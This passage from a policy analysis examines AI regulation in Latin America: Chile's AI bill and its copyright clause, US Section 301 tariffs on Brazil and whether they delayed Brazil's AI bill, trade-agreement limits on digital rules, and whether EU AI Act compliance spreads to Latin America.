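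Some critics wanted more protection. Experts consulted in 2024 recommended more audits and doubted that the agency could find high-risk systems, since companies without the means to comply would not declare them. Amunátegui and colleagues note that the bans do not cover tampering with the data used to train a model.

The Science Ministry replied that the bill requires no prior authorisation. Companies would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, and the agency would check compliance afterwards. This is a fair answer to anyone who confuses the bill with Lagomarsino's motion, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about cost, because developers would still have to build logging and human oversight into a high-risk system before selling it.

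*Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a 2025 presentation of the government's case, argued that rules would encourage innovation by building trust, and that supervised trials would let startups learn without facing penalties. It warned against complete dependence on regulatory frameworks "defined by others", but it also credited European rules, UNESCO and the OECD as sources.

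The Catholic University's alternative would also leave Chile importing its rules, though from standards bodies. The study recommends separate laws for each sector, together with common technical standards for building and training models. A developer certified under an international standard, or under the framework from the US agency NIST, would be legally presumed to have taken due care, and courts would decide on compensation. The proposal has one advantage over the bill, because its training standards would apply to a model whatever its eventual use.

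### The copyright exception

The wording of the copyright clause in Boric's bill closely follows Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, not the AI Act. The clause would have allowed the extraction, comparison, classification or other statistical analysis of language, sound or images from large collections of works, as long as this was not a disguised way of exploiting the works. EU copyright law also permits data mining, but lets rights holders opt out when the purpose is commercial.

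José Antonio Kast, who succeeded Boric in March 2026, opposed much of what the previous government had done, but his ministers kept this idea. On 22 April they put a similar clause into a large economic reform bill. The clause would have made such copying lawful without payment or permission. Organisations of writers, journalists and artists objected.

The Chamber rejected the clause on 20 May by 104 votes to 43, with 7 abstentions, according to *Provision in Kast's sweeping reform bill* by EU SEE, which monitors conditions for civil society. EU SEE describes the whole bill as rejected, but the Chamber rejected only the clause. *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes*, a weekly record of bills by the business association CNC, shows that the Senate's finance committee approved the reform in general on 17 June.

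The finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of the clause in July. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the clause belonged in the reform. Brazil's Senate, by contrast, wants AI developers to pay for the works they use. In both countries, organised artists have influenced the outcome more than any foreign regulatory model.

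### A new government and a different model

The Senate's committee on science and future challenges was still studying the AI bill in mid-June 2026, according to CNC. In August, Schwab and colleagues described Brazil and Chile as legislating ahead of several G7 countries. By the end of that month, Kast's government was preparing to replace the entire text of Chile's bill.

Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, called Boric's bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and criticised its basis in European law, which focuses on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August that the replacement would look to the United States and Singapore and try to encourage investment and innovation. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, Corvalán (2026) reported that experts warned the government would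 have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

The appeal to investment suggests competition, and the choice of new models suggests imitation of different countries. But the United States has no federal AI statute and Singapore relies mainly on guidance and sector rules, so Kast's drafters have to write most of the bill themselves, whereas Boric's could take whole articles from Europe. That may be one reason the government had still not filed the replacement in early November, though T13 had expected it within days.

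The committee's five senators, from both left and right, stopped waiting and voted unanimously to approve the bill in general, which made it ready for the full Senate, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reports. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the ministry's proposal by then. On 4 November, La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos de la inteligencia* (2026) still listed bans and fines of up to 20,000 UTM in the bill.

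The vote approved the bill in general, which in Chile means only that legislators want a law on the subject. The government can still replace every article without changing the bill's number or its place in the procedure. The Chamber would then have to vote on the Senate's changes.

Deputies have accepted narrower rules more readily. In July, 128 of them voted to approve in principle a separate bill on deepfakes, which recognises a "right to digital integrity" and places requirements on platforms and content creators (Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026)).

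Boric's government could write a full AI bill quickly because Europe had already done much of the drafting. But the bill depended heavily on his government. Eleven ministries sponsored it, and a new government took over all of them in March 2026. Few groups in Chile had as much stake in the European text as artists, banks and manufacturers had in Brazil's bill. Those groups had gained clauses they wanted to keep through years of bargaining.

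Kast's government has treated Chile's data protection law, which also draws on European rules, more gently than the AI bill. It sought to delay the law but left its main duties in place. The law had already been enacted, which makes it harder to undo, and it could lead to an EU adequacy decision.

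## United States tariffs and trade agreements

While Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was putting off its vote on the AI bill, the United States was raising tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly because of how Brazil treats American technology companies. American business groups had also asked their government to act against the bill. The formal findings against Brazil do not mention the bill, but negotiators may have discussed it, and deputies may have feared that passing it would bring more tariffs.

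### How a domestic rule becomes a tariff dispute

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it judges unfair. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade agency, runs the cases. It must request consultations with the foreign government and take public comments before it acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices* (2025). It usually decides within twelve months whether a practice is "actionable", meaning tariffs or other measures may follow.

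A practice is actionable under Section 301 if it is unreasonable or discriminatory and also burdens or restricts American commerce. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), which opened the Brazilian case, defines "unreasonable" broadly enough to include a practice that is "unfair and inequitable" but violates no international right of the United States. A government can therefore lose a case even if it has kept all its treaty promises, and USTR both brings the complaint and decides it.

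Suppose Brazil required American developers to test their AI models before offering them to the public. A developer could tell USTR that the tests cost money and delay sales. If USTR agreed that the requirement was unfair, it could put a tariff on Brazilian sugar. Sugar mills, which had never cared about the testing requirement before, would then lose American customers and have a reason to ask their deputies to drop it.

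### The case against Brazil

President Trump ordered the investigation, and USTR opened it on 15 July 2025. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in the announcement that it concerned "attacks on American social media companies" and other unfair practices. The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, lower tariffs for Mexico and India, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

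In August 2025 the United States imposed a 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods under emergency powers, on top of the 10% it had charged on imports from nearly every country since April. Technology rules were only one of the motives. PYMNTS, citing a New York Times report, noted that the trade measures had not freed Trump's ally Jair Bolsonaro, the former Brazilian president, from house arrest.

Brazil rejected the allegations. It called Section 301 a "unilateral instrument" and said that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) should settle their disputes there. At a Brazilian Senate hearing on the case in September 2025, the trade specialist Welber Barral described Section 301 as an instrument of political pressure. He also warned that the investigation was so broad that the United States could choose the outcome (Barral, 2025).

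USTR requested consultations the day it opened the case, but the two governments did not hold them until April 2026. By then Washington needed Section 301 more, because it had lifted the 40% tariff on some farm products in November 2025 (PRIA, *US Cuts Brazil Tariffs*) and the US Supreme Court had struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026.

On 1 June 2026 USTR found Brazilian practices in all six areas actionable and proposed a 25% tariff. The digital findings concerned court orders and payments. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) summarises them:

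- Brazilian courts secretly ordered X, Meta and Google to remove political content and suspend accounts. Brazil blocked X from August to October 2024 and has blocked Rumble, a video platform, since February 2025.
- Brazil's central bank both regulates payments and runs Pix, the national instant payment system. It makes financial institutions with more than 500,000 accounts offer Pix and display it at least as prominently as rival services.

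The Government of Brazil replied on 1 July in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), accusing USTR of treating policy disagreements as unfair trade. It argued that the courts' orders applied the same law to Brazilian and foreign companies, and that a company operating abroad must expect penalties if it ignores a local court. It also described Pix as open to American firms. Google Pay had at one point been the largest company initiating Pix payments for customers, and the US Federal Reserve runs its own instant payment system.

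Public Citizen, an American consumer group, supported Brazil on the first point. It told USTR that Brazilian courts had also issued blocking or removal orders to TikTok (before its sale to American investors), Kwai and Telegram. This is good evidence that the judges were not singling out American companies. It doesn't rebut the complaint that some orders reached accounts and posts outside Brazil, since even a neutral law could have that effect.

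Greer imposed the 25% tariff on Brazilian goods on 15 July 2026, after a hearing with 77 witnesses, according to USTR (2026). It took effect a week later. It was the first major single-country tariff under Section 301 since the Supreme Court's ruling (Greenberg Traurig, *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil*, 2026). USTR's fact sheet lists beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy among the exempt goods.

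Brazil kept negotiating. Its government says the United States promised in August to send terms of reference for a possible trade agreement but had not sent them by late November. On 25 November USTR instead proposed a 10% tariff on finished aircraft and higher duties on sugar imported above the American quota. The July tariff had exempted both, which in effect left the United States with more to threaten. Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026) reports that Greer said the new duties were "intended to help bring Brazil to the table".

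The sugar duty would be $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026). Raw sugar was trading at about $0.40 per kilogram at the time, so the duty would exceed its price.

Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports that Brazil's government called the proposed tariffs unacceptable and said it would not yield to this type of threat. The government still wanted a negotiated solution but kept open the options of a WTO case and reciprocal measures. The public can comment on the proposed duties until 30 December, and USTR will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

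### Which digital rules the United States named

The AI bill is not among the practices that USTR found actionable. USTR also did not mention it in the digital complaints that opened the case or in its reasons for the tariff.

| Brazilian measure | Opening notice, July 2025 | Findings, June 2026 | Reasons for the tariff, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret court orders to platforms | Named | Actionable | Named |
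| Rules favouring Pix | Named | Actionable | Named |
| Supreme Court ruling on platforms' liability for users' posts | Named | No finding | Not named |
| Limits on sending personal data abroad | Named | No finding | Not named |
| Bills on digital markets | Not named | Not addressed | Not named |
| AI bill | Not named | Not addressed | Not named |

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the bill included, and its comments of 1 July are the best confirmation that it was left out. CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among nine kinds of Brazilian barrier and acknowledged that the determination did not address them. It asked USTR to pursue them through other trade channels.

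The 2026 edition of USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers, released on 31 March, has eight pages on Brazil. The Rio Times (2026) lists their targets as Pix, a proposed digital competition law, import taxes on small parcels and the regulation of social media. The AI bill is not on this list, though a newspaper's summary could leave out a minor item.

Business groups had complained about the AI bill from the start. Agência Pública's *How Trump's trade war with Brazil serves Big Tech's interests* (2025) describes how CCIA made the bill a priority in February 2025, five months before the Section 301 case began. In August 2025 the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a lobby for American exporters and investors, told USTR that the bill and several other digital measures would undermine American leadership in AI. NFTC (2025) also argued that these measures would keep American and Chinese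 companies from competing fairly in Brazil.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brazil Section 301 USTR Approved* (2026) explains how the bill could matter even though it is not in the findings. In the letter, dated 1 July, the Chamber describes proposed AI legislation as "beyond the scope of this investigation" but urges USTR to address it in its talks with Brazil. The Chamber wanted USTR to use its leverage without imposing the 25% tariff, which it opposed because of the harm to American manufacturers.

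Dropping the AI bill would not resolve any of USTR's published findings on Brazil, but a promise to weaken it could still help close a deal. USTR has a practical reason to leave the bill out of its findings, since it is hard to show that a rule burdens American commerce before anyone has had to obey it.

If the bill passes, USTR may find its copyright chapter easier to challenge than its risk tiers. The Senate text would require developers to pay copyright holders who live in Brazil for the use of their works, but to pay those abroad only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent rights. American developers might therefore have to pay while American authors received nothing, and USTR could call that discrimination. A requirement to check hiring software for bias would be harder to challenge because it would apply equally to a Brazilian bank and an American software company.

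In its investigation, USTR made no finding on data transfers "at this time", so it has not cleared Brazil's data protection law. Brazil's regulator relied on that law in its 2024 case against Meta over AI training. USTR has listed the law as a trade barrier in several annual reports, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The agreements with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala

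Other governments have accepted limits on digital regulation in return for better trade terms. Agência Pública's *How the US government used tariff deals to weaken Big Tech regulation* (2026) counted at least ten countries that had agreed to digital clauses by the end of 2025. In the clearest exchange, outside Latin America, Indonesia promised to address barriers to digital trade and provide certainty about data transfers, and the US tariff rate on its goods fell from 32% to 19%.

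Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala signed frameworks for similar deals. All four promised to support a permanent WTO ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. Argentina also agreed not to discriminate against American digital services and products, and to recognise the United States as a suitable destination for personal data. None of the clauses that Agência Pública describes mentions AI.

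The WTO promise concerns customs duties, so it has little to do with AI safety, but it shows how much Brazil's position differs from its neighbours'. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Brazil's digital power grab punishes America and helps China*, complains that Brazil alone blocked a longer renewal of the existing ban on these duties. It also criticises the AI bill.

The promise not to discriminate could matter much more. Burcu Kilic, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, told Agência Pública that such a clause can in practice prevent any regulation of digital services. A law on search engines, for example, would apply almost entirely to American companies, so the US government could call it discriminatory even if it never mentioned nationality. A digital services tax limited to companies with very large revenues would face the same objection.

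The argument applies especially to rules on frontier models. If Argentina required developers to test every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, nearly all the companies affected would be American or Chinese, and none would be Argentine. Argentina could reply that the threshold treats every developer alike, as Brazil said of its court orders. Which side is right depends on whether "discrimination" refers to what a law says or to whom it affects. USTR has shown in Brazil's case that it will act on a law's effects.

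Kilic goes a little too far in saying that countries lose the ability to impose any regulation. A use-level rule on credit scoring would mostly bind local banks, so Washington would struggle to call it an attack on American companies. The clauses therefore put more pressure on model-level rules than on the use-level rules that most Latin American bills contain. Argentina could also reduce the risk by accepting test results that developers have already prepared for the EU.

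When Malaysia made a similar promise, its government added a footnote affirming its right to regulate in the public interest, but the version on the White House website omits the footnote. A Latin American government that wants to keep the right to require AI testing would need such language in the text that both sides sign.

Argentina may have to defend the data clause it agreed with the United States to the European Commission. Argentina has an EU adequacy decision, and the Commission considers where data may be sent next when it reviews such decisions. Jamila Venturini, who heads a Latin American digital rights organisation, sees the clause as a way around Argentina's data protection law, which requires people's consent before their data goes to third parties.

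It is unclear how firmly these promises will hold. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), the director of Public Citizen's trade programme argues that Trump bullied countries into the agreements with tariffs that the Supreme Court has since found illegal. The ruling weakened the original threat, but the United States can threaten tariffs under Section 301 instead. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate investigation into forced labour covered sixty countries, and USTR announced action in those cases on 23 July 2026. When it released its annual report, USTR (2026) credited the agreements with removing long-standing barriers.

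El Salvador's light AI law did not result from its trade deal, because the legislature adopted the law in February 2025, before the first of the new tariffs. The later trade framework may discourage El Salvador from adding stricter rules, but it did not have to remove any.

### Source code and the agreement with Mexico

The USMCA, Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, has been in force since 2020 and directly affects AI testing. Article 19.16 forbids governments from demanding access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software. Regulators and courts can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if they protect it from disclosure.

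The clause would affect some forms of AI oversight much more than others:

- **Test results.** Mexico could probably require developers to run safety tests and submit the results, because a report on how a model behaves does not reveal its code.
- **Tests by a regulator.** Government testers could send requests to a model through its normal interface and record the answers. This would not require the code either.
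- **Access to a model's weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They aren't source code in the ordinary sense, but a developer could argue that demanding them exposes a protected algorithm.
- **Code review before every release.** This would probably breach the agreement, because access to the code would become a condition of sale.
- **Code review after an incident.** The exception for specific investigations should allow this.

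Mexico could pass a useful testing law without violating the USMCA, but it would need developers' cooperation for the deepest inspections. Disclosure requirements raise fewer problems, because a public summary of training data, like the one the EU requires, reveals neither code nor algorithms. Companies may still object that it exposes trade secrets.

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) provides for a joint review from July 2026, which gives the United States an opportunity to seek further concessions. *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's Discriminatory Digital Regulations*, published by Rep. Adrian Smith's office, reproduces a letter in which members of Congress list the review, the new trade agreements and Section 301 as ways to counter foreign digital rules. Mexico has no general AI law to give up, so its concern is which future laws the review might rule out.

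### Tariffs beside Brazil's legislative calendar

The dates poorly fit the claim that American pressure delayed Brazil's AI bill. If it had, the bill should have slowed when the pressure rose, and perhaps recovered when it fell.

| Period | American trade measures | Brazilian legislation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | None of the new tariffs | Senate passes the AI bill |
| February–March 2025 | CCIA complains about the AI bill | Bill goes to the Chamber |
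| April–June 2025 | 10% general tariff | Chamber committee begins hearings |
| July–September 2025 | Section 301 case opens; 40% emergency tariff | Committee completes its twelve hearings |
| November–December 2025 | Tariff relief for some farm goods | Government proposes a law to set up AI supervision |
| February–April 2026 | Supreme Court strikes down emergency tariffs; consultations | No vote on the AI bill |
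| May 2026 | Section 301 case still open | Chamber misses its dates for the AI report and vote |
| June 2026 | Findings and proposed 25% tariff | Chamber president rules out a vote; committee approves another AI bill |
| July 2026 | 25% tariff | Congress postpones the AI vote until after the elections |
| November–early December 2026 | Proposed duties on aircraft and sugar | Chamber passes the digital markets bill but does not vote on the AI bill |

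The committee kept to its schedule of hearings after the Section 301 case opened and the 40% tariff took effect. The delay came later, when it was time to agree on a text. In December 2025, with the investigation still open, the government sent Congress a bill to strengthen the legal basis for AI supervision, which suggests it had not dropped the subject to please Washington.

Between the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 and late July, neither the 40% emergency tariff nor the Section 301 tariff applied to Brazil, but the Chamber still did not vote on the bill. The threat of new tariffs remained, which could have been enough to make deputies cautious.

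The postponement on 9 June came eight days after USTR's findings, but the findings may not have caused it. The Chamber had already missed its planned vote on 27 May, and its president, Hugo Motta, gave only domestic reasons for the delay.

Two weeks later, on 23 June, the Chamber's science committee approved a different bill on AI and consumers. It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Because a committee vote carries little political risk, this is only modest evidence that AI rules were still politically possible after USTR's findings.

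The digital markets bill is the strongest evidence against explaining Brazil's legislation by American pressure alone. It attracted more direct American opposition than the AI bill. USTR criticised it in its annual report, and on 23 July 2026 members of the US Congress asked Greer to raise it in any trade talks with Brazil (Rep. Adrian Smith's office, *Smith Leads Effort to Address Brazil's Discriminatory Digital Regulations*, 2026). The Chamber still passed it in early December, about a week after Washington proposed the duties on aircraft and sugar.

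### The case that pressure chills AI rules

Alexandre Gonzales, a member of the digital rights coalition that backed the Senate's AI text, told Agência Pública in April 2026 that "the weight of the pressure fell on the artificial intelligence project". Gonzales said that bills on streaming and digital markets also changed or stalled after the tariffs, and that the weaker versions seemed meant to appease the White House and large technology companies. A government under threat may also be able to defend only a few measures, and so give up the ones it values least. That would explain why a digital markets bill later passed the Chamber and the AI bill did not.

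Agência Pública reports that the US embassy sent an economic adviser, Matthew Lowe, to Brazil's Senate to argue against a bill on streaming services, and that the bill did not come to a vote. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple met with senior Brazilian officials and Supreme Court justices during the tariff dispute. PYMNTS reports that Brazil's government was drafting AI rules at the time, and that Vice President Geraldo Alckmin, the country's chief negotiator, was open to addressing the companies' concerns.

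Trade pressure can also work without a meeting. Venturini describes "widespread legislative self-censorship", in which legislators avoid regulating digital services for fear of a trade penalty. In a study cited by Agência Pública, Digital Policy Alert found that governments had changed digital policies even without signing a deal. However, its examples from Canada, Pakistan and India concern taxes on digital services, which are easier to trade away than an AI bill because a finance ministry can cut a tax quickly and both sides can calculate its value.

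Jonathan McHale, CCIA's vice president for digital trade, said that the relationship between the trade agreements and delays in regulation varies by country and that "it is not always possible to draw a direct or consistent link". His statement does not rule out that pressure has an effect. Gonzales and McHale both have an interest in the answer, since Gonzales campaigned for the AI bill and McHale represents companies that would have to obey it.

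Tariffs cannot explain the concessions the Senate made in late 2024, before Trump took office. If the Chamber weakens the bill further, it could be continuing a trend that Brazilian industry started before the tariffs.

### The case that pressure hardens resistance

Tariffs can make a regulation more popular by turning it into a question of national independence. After 25 November, a deputy who opposed the digital markets bill risked appearing to give in to Washington. Brazil's official statements also became tougher. In 2025 the government mostly disputed the allegations and recommended going to the WTO, but by November 2026 it said it would not yield to threats and mentioned reciprocal measures.

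Brazil passed a law to protect children online in 2025, during the tariff dispute. CCIA had complained to USTR about that law too. Peru's AI regulation, which has a European-style list of banned uses, took effect in January 2026, when the 10% general tariff still applied.

But resistance has not helped the AI bill. If the tariffs had made deputies eager to show independence on all digital policy, they could have passed it along with the digital markets bill. The Workers' Party and its allies had wanted to regulate large platforms for years, so the tariffs may only have strengthened support for what they already intended to do.

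American pressure has probably not been the main cause of the AI bill's delay. Domestic disagreements, above all over copyright, are enough to explain it, and the Chamber has shown that it will pass a bill that Washington dislikes more. The tariff dispute may still have made the government less willing to fight for the AI bill, and nothing in the public record rules this out.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

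The Chamber's report on the bill, when it appears, will be the most useful document for judging whether foreign pressure changed the text. Researchers could compare it with the Senate version and with what American companies requested. Weaker copyright payment requirements would be little evidence of foreign pressure, because Brazilian developers want them too. A new exemption for companies that already follow foreign rules would be stronger evidence if only foreign companies had asked for it.

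Records of the trade talks could show whether negotiators discussed the bill and whether its text changed soon afterwards. A promise about AI rules in any agreement between Brazil and the United States would show that the bill was part of the deal, even though USTR never made a finding on it.

The order of future events could also help show whether US pressure or domestic disagreement is delaying Brazil's AI bill. If Brazil settles the tariff dispute and the Chamber then quickly passes the bill with its copyright chapter intact, US pressure was probably holding it back. If the Chamber votes only after artists and developers reach a compromise, while the tariffs remain, domestic disagreement will look like the stronger explanation.

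A recorded vote would allow a more precise test of whether the tariffs proposed in November are affecting deputies' positions on the AI bill. The tariffs would hurt areas that make aircraft or grow sugar cane much more than areas that export neither. If deputies from the exposed areas turn against the bill while party colleagues from other areas continue to support it, the tariffs are probably the reason.

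## The pull of the European market on AI companies

Latin Americans could benefit from European AI rules even if their own governments never pass any. Suppose the EU's AI Act leads a developer to train its model to refuse help with cyberattacks. If the developer sells the same model everywhere, someone in Quito gets the same refusal as someone in Berlin. This is the de facto Brussels effect, and it depends largely on how much it would cost the developer to maintain a separate version for Europe.

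### The argument over divisibility

Compliance is divisible if a company can follow a rule in one market without changing what it does elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether compliance with AI rules is divisible.

J. Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI companies can mostly limit their compliance with European rules to the European market. The GDPR spread because companies rebuilt their data pipelines, consent tools and storage to comply with it, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, a developer can sell the same trained model in every market but vary the risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers full documentation and other customers the legal minimum. This costs little because the developer has already paid to build the model, which is the most expensive part.

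M. V. Iradukunda took the opposite view in an October 2025 post for the ILINA Program, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model as a whole, not to the systems companies build on it. Iradukunda reasoned that because customising a model for each market is expensive, the Code becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it.

They disagree less than it seems. Christoph was writing about the whole Act, much of which concerns documentation, and made an exception for frontier models. EU rules might eventually require changes to those models, which could affect what developers do worldwide if the EU specifies the changes early enough. The remaining dispute is over how many of the Code's measures a developer could limit to Europe.

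| Measure in the Code | Could a developer limit it to Europe? | Likely benefit in Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, since a copy stolen from a server in Texas is the same model | Full |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | No, if it sells the same model everywhere | Full if the developer acts on the results everywhere |
| Safety training | Only by maintaining two models | Probably full |
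| Filters that check requests and answers | Yes, by switching them off in other countries | Uncertain |
| Deciding whether the risk is low enough for release | Yes, by releasing the model only outside Europe | Uncertain |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Small, unless the AI Office shares the reports |

Iradukunda's argument is convincing for security, testing and safety training, but weaker for filters, because a filter is a separate program that a developer can turn on or off by country without changing the model.

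### A worked example

The costs below are invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a developer that sells in Europe and elsewhere. "Applying it elsewhere" includes running costs and sales lost because some customers dislike the measure. "Keeping two versions" includes separate training, testing and updates.

| Measure | Complying in Europe | Applying it elsewhere | Keeping two versions | Total with one version | Total with two versions |
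|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 20 | 8 | 30 | **28** | 50 |
| Filter beside the model | 20 | 8 | 2 | 28 | **22** |
| Documents for customers | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | **5.5** |

The developer pays to comply in Europe whether it keeps one version or two, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. One global version is cheaper whenever applying the measure elsewhere costs less than keeping two versions. In this example, the safety training spreads to Latin America, while the filter and the documents stay in Europe.

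A developer may keep two versions of a model if customers outside Europe object strongly to the safety training. Suppose security firms there want a model that answers questions about cyberattacks, and the training would cost the developer $40 million in lost sales and running costs outside Europe instead of $8 million. The developer would then keep two versions, because they would cost $50 million and a single version would cost $60 million. Latin American governments would have little influence on this choice, because most of the lost sales would probably be in larger markets such as the United States.

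The developer could also leave Europe. With the original figures for safety training, complying would cost at least $28 million. If the developer earns less than that in Europe, it would do better to withdraw, and Latin American users would not benefit from the rule.

The timing of a rule also affects whether companies apply it outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change to a basic feature early in development, which leaves a company maintaining two sets of technology in parallel. A rule introduced before training can make separate versions expensive in this way. If the rule comes after training, the developer may instead add a filter for Europe alone, which is why Christoph thinks the EU must specify its requirements early.

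### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has since listed 21 full signatories, none of them Chinese. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so those providers' signatures matter most for frontier safety.

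AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code's safety chapter would make frontier companies' practices safer by turning the EU AI Act's general duties into concrete standards. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

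Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that Meta must still obey the Act. But Meta's own way of complying may change its models less than the Code's measures would. Iradukunda's prediction therefore doesn't cover Meta or the Chinese developers, whose models Latin Americans can also use.

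Meta did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Labels can cross borders more easily than paperwork, since an image generated in Madrid with a mark in its file may still carry that mark when someone opens it in Montevideo. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would also label content outside Europe, since removing the labels could look dishonest.

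### What companies have changed so far

Sceptics expected the Act to have a limited effect on companies outside Europe. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted important effects in some markets but no comprehensive global standard. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) found the Brussels effect less apparent for AI than it had been for online shopping and social media.

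*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that only 13% have a formal AI governance framework. Of the companies with one, 53% cite the AI Act, and 47% of those that cite it have their headquarters outside the EU.

About 205 companies therefore cite the Act, and about 96 of them are based outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of this non-EU group, or about 34 companies. North America, non-EU Europe and Asia together seem to account for about 92% of the group, which would leave about eight companies in the rest of the world, including Latin America.

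The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU, so their location doesn't support Hajdari's description of them as having no legal obligation to follow it. Many of the 96 may be obeying the law. Greenleaf separates this direct legal reach from voluntary adoption for the same reason. To measure voluntary adoption, researchers would need to know whether a company follows the Act for products it never sells in Europe.

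Citing a law is also easier than changing a product. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy that requires a human to review individual AI decisions. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, proposes a better test: whether people can find out that a company is using AI and challenge harmful results.

AI companies' privacy documents contain little sign of the Act. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied documents from eleven developers in five countries up to August 2025. Only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, for three reasons:

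- A privacy policy is an odd place to describe tests for dangerous abilities.
- The study ended in the month when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- Some developers had started to replace the names of laws with phrases such as "applicable laws".

The study better supports Christoph's point that companies can easily tailor documents. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. Anthropic's policy has a section on people's rights under Brazilian data protection law, and Meta has separate Brazilian terms for its AI services. Brazil is the only Latin American country that Tao and colleagues discuss, and the companies probably wrote these Brazilian texts because of Brazil's own law.

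One of OpenAI's privacy changes did spread beyond Europe. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over alleged GDPR violations. About a month later, OpenAI expanded its privacy policy and added documents explaining how users could opt out of having their data used for training. By 2025 both its European and general policies offered the opt-out, so a user in Bogotá could use it too. Tao and colleagues caution that such timing doesn't prove cause, but the sequence here suggests that the ban may have prompted the change.

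Other changes have stayed in Europe. In November 2026 Meta settled a case under the EU's Digital Services Act and avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users of Facebook and Instagram report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The change affects buttons and menus, which a company can easily vary by country. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that much of the Act would not spread through companies.

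A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta, citing regulatory uncertainty, said it would not offer the EU its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Latin Americans could then use models that were unavailable in Europe and had no safety measures made for the European market.

There seems to be no public example of a developer that gives Europeans a more safely trained frontier model than it sells elsewhere. This fits Iradukunda's argument, but developers might have trained their models the same way without the Code. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026, days before enforcement began, how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. That doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model because of the Code. Dated internal records would be better evidence,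 for instance if they showed that a developer added a test after reading a draft of the Code and then changed its global model because of the result.

### Latin American firms that sell into Europe

If a firm in Medellín sells an employer in Madrid software for sorting job applications, the software is high-risk under the Act, and the firm will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. If the firm uses OpenAI's model, OpenAI remains responsible for the duties on the model, but the firm is responsible for the finished software.

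The firm faces the same choice as the developer in the worked example. If two versions cost too much, it will sell the European version in Colombia too, and Colombian job applicants will benefit.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of spread particularly likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. A Peruvian bank that scores only Peruvians has no European version of its system to reuse, so its loan applicants still depend on Peru's own rules.

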